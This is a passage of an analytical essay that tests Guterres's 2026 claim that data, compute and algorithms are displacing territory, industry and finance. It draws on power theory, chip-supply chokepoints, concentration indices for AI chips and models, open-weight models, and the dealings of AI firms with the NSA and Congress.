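Spending has risen accordingly. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The $33 million training run would be about a third of one percent of that quarter's cost. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected AI investment for the year at nearly $700 billion and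 said that even this would not meet demand. Use is growing faster than the cost of each operation is falling.

### What the list leaves out

Guterres's September list omits talent, energy, capital and access to users. In July he named both talent and investment among the concentrated resources, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports.

Talent is mostly a means to better algorithms and data. It also follows compute, since researchers want to run large experiments and the companies that can afford them pay well. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But talent also matters apart from compute, because people still choose OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A company with plenty of chips could waste most of them through poor judgement. Talent would matter less as a separate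 source of power if AI agents learned to make those choices well.

Computing capacity, as used here, includes energy. A chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, so the 20,000 chips in the example would need 20 megawatts before cooling and could not run without it. A country with spare electricity can attract data centres, but unless it also has chips or some say over the companies that own them, it mainly supplies space and power for computing that others control.

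Capital pays for data, computing capacity and algorithms. Chips and computing time made up 54 to 62 percent of spending at the AI companies whose spending Epoch AI could break down. In his Geneva speech, Guterres said private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and he called public investment in poor countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison. Capital is necessary for power at the frontier of AI but not sufficient, because money doesn't always buy chips promptly, or at all if an export control blocks the sale.

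Access to users has the strongest case for being added to Guterres's list. It is partly a means to the other inputs, since users bring in data and revenue. But if hundreds of millions of people consult a company's assistant every day, that company can influence what they read, buy and believe, even if a rival's model is slightly better. Because methods spread within months, competing models may often be close in quality, and habit and the default settings on phones and office software could then matter more than a small technical lead. Guterres's three terms don't quite cover this influence, although it is close to what worried him in January, when he spoke of a handful of individuals who could dictate the terms of public debate.

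## Whether these have displaced territory, industry and finance

A government can have plenty of data, computing capacity and good algorithms and still fail to influence what others do. Whether these resources have displaced territory, industry and finance therefore depends on the definition of power, and Guterres's claim is easier to defend under some definitions than others.

### What counts as power

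Scholars of international relations have long tended to treat power as a stock of resources, such as soldiers, people, steel and gold. Guterres seems to do the same when he lists one set of resources for the past and another for the present.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, treated power as a relation between people instead. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured it as a difference between two probabilities:

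amount of power = P(B does it, if A acts) − P(B does it, if A does not act)

Dahl considered resources only the "base" of power, and he called the base inert. Someone has to use it, for instance by making a threat or a promise, and the other side has to respond. Suppose a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99 percent chance if the teacher threatens to fail him. The teacher's power over his holiday reading is the difference, 0.98.

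Dahl also doubted that anyone could add up power of different kinds. He could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought it impossible to say which of them had more power without treating the two relationships as comparable. The same is true of states. A country may be able to slow a rival's AI industry but not to reopen a sea lane, and there is no common scale for weighing one ability against the other.

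The British scholar Susan Strange was more interested in who sets the conditions under which everyone else has to act. She called this structural power, and described it in *States and Markets* (1988) as the power "to decide how things shall be done", in a passage that Gwynn, in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, reprints. Strange found four sources of it, and Guterres's terms fit them roughly as follows:

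| Structure | Who has power in it | Guterres's nearest terms |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Those who can threaten or protect others, especially with violence | Territory, loosely |
| Production | Those who decide what people make and how | Industry, and computing capacity |
| Finance | Those who control the supply of credit | Finance |
| Knowledge | Those who hold knowledge and set the terms of access to it | Data and algorithms |

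Guterres's claim has to be read using Strange's structural sense of power. Owning a data centre does not by itself give a state influence, so a list of resources can't establish the claim. Dahl's measure, which requires a particular act and a particular response, would miss most of what worried Guterres. Without being threatened by anyone, a small country can end up running its hospitals on a foreign model, with no say in its price, language or rules. Dahl's measure is still a useful check, because structural power matters little if it never changes what anyone does.

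In Strange's terms, the claim is that knowledge and one new branch of production are gaining on everything else. This is hard to test because the same country often leads in several structures at once, which obscures which of its advantages was responsible when it gets its way. In the 1987 article *The Persistent myth of lost hegemony*, Strange concluded that the United States was dominant in all four structures.

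### The case for displacement

Money, goods and information travel through networks in which a few hubs carry far more traffic than the rest. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe two ways a state can exploit such a hub. It can collect information from what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

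One of their two main cases is financial messaging, in particular SWIFT, which banks use to communicate about international payments. The United States and its allies could use it to monitor others and to shut them out, as long as they agreed with each other. The United States could collect information through the internet without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off from it.

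Hubs tend to last because people join a network to reach others already on it, and anyone who leaves alone loses those connections. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the resulting advantage by an actor's position in a network. An actor can hold a good position without being large. The Netherlands, for example, has little land and no large army, but makers of the most advanced chips depend on the Dutch company ASML.

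AI seems to offer states both a way to gather information about other countries and a way to restrict their access to something they need. A company whose assistant answers questions from ministries, banks and newspapers around the world could learn a lot about them, and a government with authority over that company might compel it to share what it learns. Advanced chips are already a chokepoint. If AI becomes an input to most kinds of work, a state that controls access to it will have leverage over other countries that once required a navy or a banking system.

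Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist, went further in *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs. He argued that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors in their own right, with a kind of sovereignty over the digital spaces where people increasingly live, trade and argue. If he is right, territory has lost more of its importance than Guterres suggested, because some of the main holders of power have no territory.

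Some governments without much AI of their own describe their position in similar terms. Philip Davis, the prime minister of the Bahamas, told the same General Debate that his country faced "colonisation by data" that "does not arrive with ships and flags", as IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026) reports. He complained that digital platforms could take information from developing societies and give them back versions of their own identities shaped by others. This is power in Strange's knowledge structure, and platforms can exercise it without occupying any land.

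AI also has military and economic uses. According to the UN, increasingly powerful AI chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield by July 2026. A drone that recognises its target can keep flying towards it after the enemy jams the drone's link to its pilot. Companies can add labour by running AI agents on more chips.

President Trump put the displacement thesis more boldly than Guterres did. Moyo reports that he told the Assembly, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," using his preferred name for AI. This forecast does not specify what the winner would win or how. But such a belief in Washington can matter even if it is wrong, because it affects what the government spends money on and what it refuses to sell.

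### What compute is made of

Computing capacity is the easiest of the three new sources of power to deny to others, and the most like territory, industry and finance. Chips are made in factories that are among the most expensive and exacting ever built. They run in data centers, which need land, electricity and usually water for cooling. A million chips at full load need about as much electricity as one large nuclear reactor produces, not counting cooling. Building on that scale also depends on finance because it takes a great deal of capital.

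In June 2026 Guterres called on AI companies to disclose how much carbon their systems emit and how much water and land they use, according to the Associated Press article *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* (2026). That request is hard to reconcile with the contrast he drew in September between industry and computing capacity. A data centre is an industrial plant, and the country that hosts it can tax it, regulate it or shut it down.

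Edward Fishman argues in Foreign Affairs that a country needs a near monopoly, not just a market lead, to control a chokepoint. By his figures, Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), and the dollar is on one side of nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions. Algorithms fall far short of this standard, since rivals tend to learn new methods for building AI within months. No country has a near monopoly on data in general either, though a company may have one on its own customers' records. Of Guterres's three new sources of power, only computing capacity clearly meets the standard, and it does so through chips, an industrial product. Finance and mineral refining, both older sources of power, also meet it.

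Territory also still matters because it gives states legal jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman stress that only a state with physical or legal jurisdiction over a hub can exploit it, and that the hubs are mostly in a few rich countries, above all the United States. This is a problem for Bremmer's thesis. Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world, but it can't sell an advanced chip to a Chinese customer if Washington forbids it. The kind of territory that matters has changed, however. States used to want land for its harvests, minerals and conscripts, but they may now gain more from a few square kilometres that contain the right factory.

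Power over information networks is not new either. Farrell and Newman cite historians' work on Britain before the First World War, when the country had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure of international trade and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Guterres leaves this out when he describes territory, industry and finance as shaping the balance of power until AI.

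Recent wars are another difficulty for Guterres's thesis. He told the Assembly that force was outpacing diplomacy and that "military budgets soar", according to SAnews' *The world must govern power through law, not force* (2026). The conflicts he listed are largely over territory, and the armies fighting them still use up shells, missiles and soldiers. Iran, his own example from August, is the most awkward case because it used its coastline to hold off the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies.

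Armies have only begun to use AI, so it may be too early to rule out displacement. AI may also add much more to a state's ability to find and destroy targets than to its ability to make a government give in, which are different kinds of power on Dahl's account. But if data, compute and algorithms already determined the balance of power, a contest between the United States and Iran should have been among the easiest to predict.

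### Inventing a technology and using it

Even if AI does come to matter more than anything else, the countries with the best AI companies won't necessarily gain the most. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the economic rise of nations has depended mainly on how widely they spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, through their economies, and much less on inventing them first or dominating the newest industry.

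Ding's evidence is historical. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, which looked like the industry of the future, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across American manufacturing, helped by schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later Japan overtook American companies in consumer electronics and memory chips, but it did not become the leading economic power that many people expected. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it was better at using computers throughout its economy.

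A made-up example applies the argument to AI. Country A has the best model, which makes a firm 20 percent more productive, but only 5 percent of its firms use it well. Country B has an older model that makes a firm 15 percent more productive, and 40 percent of its firms use it well. If all firms are the same size, A's economy gains 1 percent and B's gains 6 percent. B would gain more from training more people than from spending the same money to catch up with A's model.

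Ding's theory also suggests that many countries are much further behind than a comparison of models would show. Free models won't do much for people without an internet connection, and Guterres said in July that a third of humanity was still offline, according to Global Issues.

This pattern may not hold for AI, for two reasons. First, a company that runs its model on its own computers can cut off a foreign customer within hours, whereas the inventor of a machine tool could not disable every copy abroad. Second, none of the technologies Ding studied could do research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, as OpenAI and Anthropic hope, a lead of a few months might grow too large for followers to make up by using older models well. Open-weight models weaken the first reason, since nobody can withdraw a file that others have already downloaded. The second depends on how much research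 speeds up, which is uncertain.

Ding's argument weakens the case for algorithms as a source of power more than it weakens the case for compute. A country that wants 40 percent of its firms to use AI all day needs many chips to run the models, or a reliable supplier that has them. Widespread use makes computing capacity more important, along with the electricity and money it requires.

### Chips for rare earths

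The American controls on chip sales to China are a better test than most because the two countries have different strengths. The United States has authority over Nvidia and the main suppliers of chip-design software, while China refines most of the world's rare earths.

In 2025 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on China, and China restricted exports of rare earths. Henry Farrell recounts in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said China had "cornered the market". In June the two governments announced a "framework deal". Farrell and Newman, in Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, describe this as the moment when the United States began to discover what it was like to have its own methods used against it. They report that American officials have since acknowledged making concessions on semiconductor controls in return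 for China easing restrictions that were crippling the American car industry. Synopsys and Cadence could again sell chip-design software in China, and Nvidia could again sell its H20, an AI chip weaker than its best.

China later won more concessions. It closed its market to American goods, counting on pressure from farm states, and set out comprehensive controls on critical minerals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing interdependence* describes how China persuaded the administration to roll back tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions.

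Someone who thinks the new sources of power have displaced the old can point out that China valued access to chips and design software enough to demand it in the trade war, alongside relief from tariffs. The controls had also hurt China, which would hardly have relied on smugglers so much if it had had other ways to get enough chips.

A sceptic will point out that the United States held the stronger position in compute but relaxed its control over it because its car factories needed metals. The pressure came from refining, which is heavy industry, and from farming, which depends on territory.

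The sceptic has the stronger case, though not by as much as it first seems. Nvidia had lobbied for permission to sell to China, so the rare earths were probably not the only reason for the H20 concession, which was also limited. A car plant without magnets stops within weeks, while an AI industry with too few chips falls behind over years. In a bargain struck within a few months, the faster threat will tend to prevail even if the slower one would do more damage. The administration may have made a bad trade, giving up a long-term advantage in computing for short-term relief. Still, if compute had replaced industry as a source of power, China should not have been able to use its refineries to obtain any of it.

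That year the European Union accepted high American tariffs in exchange for access to the American market, even though having ASML on its territory gave it a chokepoint in chip production. Perhaps its members could not agree to use the chokepoint, or they feared losing American military protection. Either explanation fits Dahl's point that the base of power is inert, meaning that a resource does little by itself. In the second case, the security structure would have outweighed a strong position in technology.

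### Replacement or multiplication

The evidence is against the strong version of Guterres's claim, in which a state rich in data, compute and algorithms can do without territory, industry and finance. No state has become a major power through AI while lacking industry, energy and money, and a state without them would have trouble getting the compute.

A weaker version is that AI forms a new layer on top of the old sources and multiplies what they can do. Haggart and Germain (2025), in *Strangely inspired*, revise Strange's theory in much this way. They treat knowledge as something that runs through security, production and finance instead of standing beside them. They also take up a criticism by the political scientist Carla Norrlöf, that Strange never explained convincingly how her structures interact. Multiplication is one crude answer. For some particular purpose, such as making drones:

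strength = old resources × gain from AI

Suppose country A starts with 100 units of drone production, B with 80 and C with 20. AI raises A's output by 10 percent and B's by 50 percent, and doubles C's. They end up with 110, 120 and 40. AI has put B ahead of A and so determined which is stronger, even though neither could make drones without factories. C gained the most proportionally but is still far behind.

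This gives Guterres's "increasingly" a fairly exact meaning. AI determines which countries rank higher when their older resources are close, and it does so in more cases as the gains from AI grow and become more unequal. If all countries get similar models within a few months and use them about equally well, the gains even out and the older resources determine the ranking again. Those resources also partly determine how much a country gains from AI, because chips, power stations and engineers cost money, so countries that were already strong will often get the larger multiplier too.

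The weaker claim holds, and it applies best to the United States and China, which both have large armies, industries and supplies of capital. A lasting difference in AI could well tip the balance of power between them. The older resources still largely determine how much AI countries like the Bahamas or Bangladesh can afford to use.

The strong claim could still come true. If AI systems learned to design, build and run factories with little human help, a country with a lead in AI might turn it into industrial and military strength faster than any rival could respond. The country would still need land, minerals and energy, but its existing factories would matter much less. Trump's remark about superintelligence makes most sense as a bet on such an outcome. But Guterres was describing the present, and in 2026 a shortage of magnets could still make the leading AI power change its chip policy.

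## How concentrated the power is

Guterres called the new power "highly-concentrated" but did not say which resource he meant, who holds it, or how much concentration counts as high. Checking the claim requires defining all three, and the result depends heavily on whether the holders are companies or countries. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, but no single company owns more than about a quarter of them.

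### A measure of concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of every holder's squared percentage share:

index = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

Suppose five companies have 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent of a market. The index is the sum of the squared shares, 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100, or 2,650. Squaring gives larger companies extra weight, so the company with 40 percent of the market accounts for about 60 percent of the index. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which here is just under four.

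The US Department of Justice's *Merger Guidelines* classify a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. A market split equally among five companies scores 2,000, and one split equally among six scores 1,667. American officials first used the 1,800 threshold in 1982, raised it in 2010 and later returned to it, so they did not choose it to make AI look concentrated.

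The guidelines use the index to judge mergers and don't cover countries. Applying it to countries treats each one as a single owner, which overstates a government's control. The US government can stop Nvidia from selling a chip to China, but it doesn't decide which models Google trains. The index is best used here for rough comparisons between layers of the industry.

### Making the chips

Guterres's claim is strongest for chipmaking. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists three steps at which one company has 80 percent or more of the world market: ASML in machines for etching the finest circuits, TSMC in producing leading-edge chips, and Nvidia in designing AI chips. An 80 percent share alone contributes 6,400 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

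Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, gives Nvidia a smaller share, about two thirds of the total computing power of AI chips from five designers. That total had reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s by the end of 2025, and it includes chips that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres. A count of chips on the open market would leave most of those out, which probably explains the gap. The higher figure matters more to a start-up looking for chips to buy, while the lower one is a better guide to who could train a large model without Nvidia's help. Even the lower share contributes about 4,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

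Google designs its own chips but still depends on TSMC to make them. TSMC's American expansion began operating in 2025, which moves some production to a second country but keeps that production within the same company. The fast memory that AI chips need comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Almost every step is therefore highly concentrated, but the steps are in different places. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could each delay production, but none of them could carry out every step alone.

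### Owning the chips and using them

Ownership is less lopsided among companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had computing power equivalent to about five million H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly 25 percent of the world's total. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

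Epoch AI estimates these figures from chip sellers' revenue, company accounts and analysts' estimates. It converts each chip into H100 equivalents using its rated peak speed, which can differ from its speed in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the customer.

These estimates put the index roughly between 1,150 and 1,600, so ownership of AI chips is probably not "highly concentrated" by the American standard, although it is moving that way. Google's 25 percent share adds 625, and Meta's share of about 10 percent adds 100. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle share another 36 percent, which adds between about 430 (if their shares are equal) and 750 (if one of them is as big as Google and Oracle has almost nothing). The rest of the world adds at most about 150, if no other owner has more than about 5 percent.

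Concentration is much higher when counted by country. The five largest owners are all American, and their combined 71 percent share alone adds more than 5,000 to the concentration index. Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, less than any one of the biggest American owners, and their share has been falling.

The Scientific Panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent and the rest of the world had 10 percent, for a concentration index of about 5,900. China's share is higher here than in Epoch AI's figures. The panel counts computing power by where the clusters are located, while Epoch AI counts it by who owns the chips. Epoch AI also leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding its middle estimate for smuggling would raise China's share in its figures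 to nearly 9 percent, still far below the US share.

The companies that develop the best-known models are often tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI put the computing power available to five American developers at the end of 2025 as follows, with wide ranges because most of them don't disclose it:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, middle estimate | 90 percent range |
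|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The index would be about 2,200 if these five developers were the whole market, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to the software that chooses what people see on Instagram and similar services, and to work in fields such as biology and robotics. When their shares are measured against all working AI chips, the five contribute only about 300 to the index.

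The narrower market is closer to what worried Guterres, since chips used to rank photos don't help build frontier models. But its index overstates the concentration because the list covers only American developers. Adding Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies would lower the index.

The gap between the two measures may also close. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than the world as a whole. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. Such trends rarely last five years, and this one would require enormous spending. But Guterres's claim could become much truer without any change in who makes or owns the chips.

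### Models and research

The Scientific Panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and all others 13. Stanford HAI counts 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. Stanford's figures come from an Epoch AI list as of February 2026. Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so the panel may have used a later version. In both counts, the United States and China account for more than four fifths of the models.

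Model releases are much less concentrated when counted by developer. OpenAI released 19 of the 95 models on Stanford's list, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, and more than a dozen other organisations each released fewer. The concentration index is about 900, roughly what it would be if eleven developers had each released the same number of models.

That number makes the industry look better than it is. Epoch AI's staff choose models by hand for their performance, historical importance or citations, and a small model included for its citations counts as much as the most capable system. The panel says that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models. But *Stanford Report*, an article on the technology site Techstrong about the AI Index, describes American and Chinese models frequently trading the top places on tests, sometimes with only a few percentage points between them.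 A customer dissatisfied with one leading developer can switch to another, an option that a chip designer dissatisfied with TSMC doesn't have.

Guterres also listed algorithms. If he meant methods, his claim is weakest here, because research is becoming less concentrated. Stanford HAI finds that China now leads in the number of AI publications and citations, and that it produced 41 of the hundred most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but the number of researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

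Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, so the most important frontier methods may be less widely known than the count of papers suggests. These methods tend to leak within months, though, and chips can't spread that way.

There seems to be no good measure of how concentrated data is. The panel says that data, like computing power and talent, is in the hands of a few firms in a few countries, but the figures it gives with that statement are about chips, cloud services, clusters and models. A share of "all data" would mean little, because a million medical records and a million holiday photos are useful for different things. The clearest evidence of unevenness is in languages. AI is developed and tested in a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, although the panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 have the foundations needed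 for inclusion.

### Users and money

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the panel, which makes users the most widely spread of the layers. Poorer countries still lag far behind, and the countries that build AI don't always use it most. According to the AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026), 61 percent of people in Singapore use generative AI, compared with 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 28.3 percent in the United States, which ranked 24th.

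The companies that serve those users are probably far fewer. Epoch AI says OpenAI alone has around a billion users, but this doesn't translate into a market share because many people use more than one assistant. The panel reports that the three largest suppliers of models to businesses that build products on them have over 60 percent of that market, and that the same is true of the three largest cloud providers. These combined shares aren't enough to calculate a concentration index. Three companies with 20 percent each and many tiny rivals would score about 1,200, but one company with 50 percent and two with 5 percent each would score at least 2,550.

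Investment is concentrated in a similar way to chip ownership, since much of the money buys chips. The United States outspends every other country on AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and Axios expected the largest cloud companies to spend nearly $700 billion. These estimates suggest that a few American companies account for well over half of the total, though the two may not cover the same things.

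The table gives the rough index for each layer where the figures allow one.

| Layer | Index by company | Index by country |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chip production | At least 6,400 | At least 6,400 |
| AI chip design | At least 4,400 | Higher still, as most designers are American |
| Ownership of AI chips | 1,150 to 1,600 | Above 5,000 |
| Largest known AI clusters | No figure | About 5,900 |
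| Notable models released in 2025 | About 900 | Above 4,100 |

Guterres was right that chip design and production are highly concentrated, whether he meant among countries or among companies. If he meant countries, he was also right about chip ownership and the development of leading models, though "a handful" overstates the number, because the United States is far ahead and only China is a serious second. If he meant companies, as his complaint about "private corporations and individuals" implies, "highly concentrated" is an exaggeration for chip ownership and wrong for the full range of notable models. The phrase is more defensible for the few developers at the frontier. It doesn't fit users or published research.

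### Countries with no compute

The index measures how much the largest holders have, so the difference between a country with a little and a country with none barely affects it. For most governments, that difference matters more than whether Google is ahead of Microsoft.

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins looked at where the AI chips in public clouds (computers that anyone can rent) are located. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises their categories as a Compute North with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a Compute South that can mainly run models developed elsewhere, and a Compute Desert with no meaningful AI compute.

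ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a later count by the same researchers found AI compute in only 33 countries. Of these, 24 had chips suited to training models, and the other nine had chips suited only to running them. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI compute, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* puts the number of countries with virtually no AI compute at more than 150.

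The researchers found 132 hubs, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. That count puts Europe level with America, though Europe plainly has less computing power. Hubs vary greatly in size, and a count of public clouds misses companies that use their chips only for their own work. Meta has about a tenth of the world's AI compute but no cloud business, so it wouldn't appear. Counting data centres of every kind misleads in the opposite direction. By Stanford's figures, the United States has 5,427 and China only 449, fewer than Germany or Britain, though China has far more AI computing power than either. Such counts can help identify countries with no computing facilities, but they are a poor way to compare the rest.

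Wealthy countries don't necessarily have AI compute. *The geography of AI compute*, a 2023 OECD pilot study, found public cloud compute suitable for training models in 13 of the OECD's mostly wealthy members, and compute suitable only for running them in four more. It found neither in the rest, which make up more than half of the membership.

A country that hosts a data centre does not necessarily control it. American companies run 87 of the hubs in the Oxford count, about two thirds. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. The host government can tax and inspect these data centres, but the US government may also have legal authority over the companies that run them. Power is therefore probably more concentrated by country than a map of data centres would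 show.

Countries without compute also tend to have little say over AI. The Scientific Panel cites a finding from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. This finding supports that part of Guterres's complaint, regardless of the index's results for companies.

### Models anyone can download

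The best evidence against Guterres's warning comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best of them are Chinese, and open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average. A hospital or ministry that runs one can keep its records in-house and adapt the model to its own language.

In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek and similar models were not too far behind the leading models in quality, and thought demand for them might be surging.

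Falling costs help too, since more organisations can now afford what only the leaders could a year or two earlier.

But running a free model still takes chips. The 40,000 AI agents in the earlier example would need the same 20,000 chips even if their model had cost nothing. A country in the Compute Desert that downloads a Chinese model will have to buy chips or rent them abroad, quite possibly from one of the five American companies that own most of them. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open weights therefore reduce the power of companies that develop models much more than the power of companies that own computers.

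A four-month lag will matter little to a clinic that wants its leaflets translated, but it may matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers have the newest model. That model could find flaws in the bank's software that an older one would miss. The panel adds that access to frontier models is becoming important for building the next generation, so the lag could matter most in AI research. It also expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. The gap between the leaders' models and those everyone else can download would then be wider than a comparison of released models shows.

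Open models also do more to spread power among companies than among countries. If the world relies on closed American models and open Chinese ones, nearly all its leading AI still comes from two countries. Alibaba or DeepSeek could keep its next model closed, and users of the current one could go on using it but would have no claim to anything better.

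## Whether power is passing from governments to companies

The "extraordinary transfer of power" that Guterres described, from governments to a few companies and individuals, doesn't require any company to have a monopoly. A company with several strong rivals can still have something the state needs, or make a choice that voters thought was theirs to make.

His claim could mean at least four things:

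- Companies can do things that states can't.
- Companies know things that states don't.
- Companies write the rules they live under.
- Companies decide matters that public institutions used to decide.

Companies commonly have skills and private knowledge that governments lack. An aircraft manufacturer can build jets that no ministry could, but this does not give it control of the air force. It would be much more serious if companies wrote the law or took over public decisions, because voters would then lose influence they had. Most of the evidence from 2026 is American, since most of the leading companies are.

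### Breaking codes

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, is the clearest case of companies matching a state at its own speciality. The US National Security Agency breaks other countries' codes and helps protect American ones. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found using an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in operation, and Anthropic published both.

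The companies shared their next findings only with the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could unlock encryption. They had not cracked it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, and one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. According to unnamed sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), all three paused, Anthropic from October and Google in November.

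On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to newer forms of encryption. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, and that they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods.

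The companies did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December), so exactly what it requested is contested. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it, which suggests that it had asked for something.

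Nobody outside the NSA can be sure whether the companies really had a capability that the state lacked, because many of the agency's best tools are secret. It may have known about some of these weaknesses for years, and an agency that reads other people's messages has a reason to keep quiet about them. But VandeHei reports that the companies' progress "spooked" the agency, and that its public warning came sooner than even the companies anticipated. The agency seems at least not to have expected private researchers to get so far so soon.

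There is better evidence that companies knew something first. The government learned of the companies' findings because the companies reported them. One rule the NSA is reportedly considering would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking result, which it probably wouldn't need if it could already count on seeing them all. For some period, a few private employees knew about flaws in the internet's security and chose when to tell the government. They had good reasons to do so quickly, since their companies rely on the same encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing it on their systems in the first half of 2027.

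But this knowledge didn't give the companies much freedom. If the reports are right, the main result of their discovery was that the government got them to stop. That is nearly the opposite of what Guterres described, but it is generally to be expected, because the more a company's research resembles a weapon, the more a government will want to control it.

### Writing the law

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators who test models would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*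 (2026). Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

A company can have innocent reasons for drafting a bill about itself. Its staff understand the technology better than most legislators do, and firms in other industries also bring draft laws to Congress. The worry is that whoever writes the first version chooses what everyone else argues about. For example, a legislator might get the definition of "catastrophic" changed without asking why the government should have to go to court.

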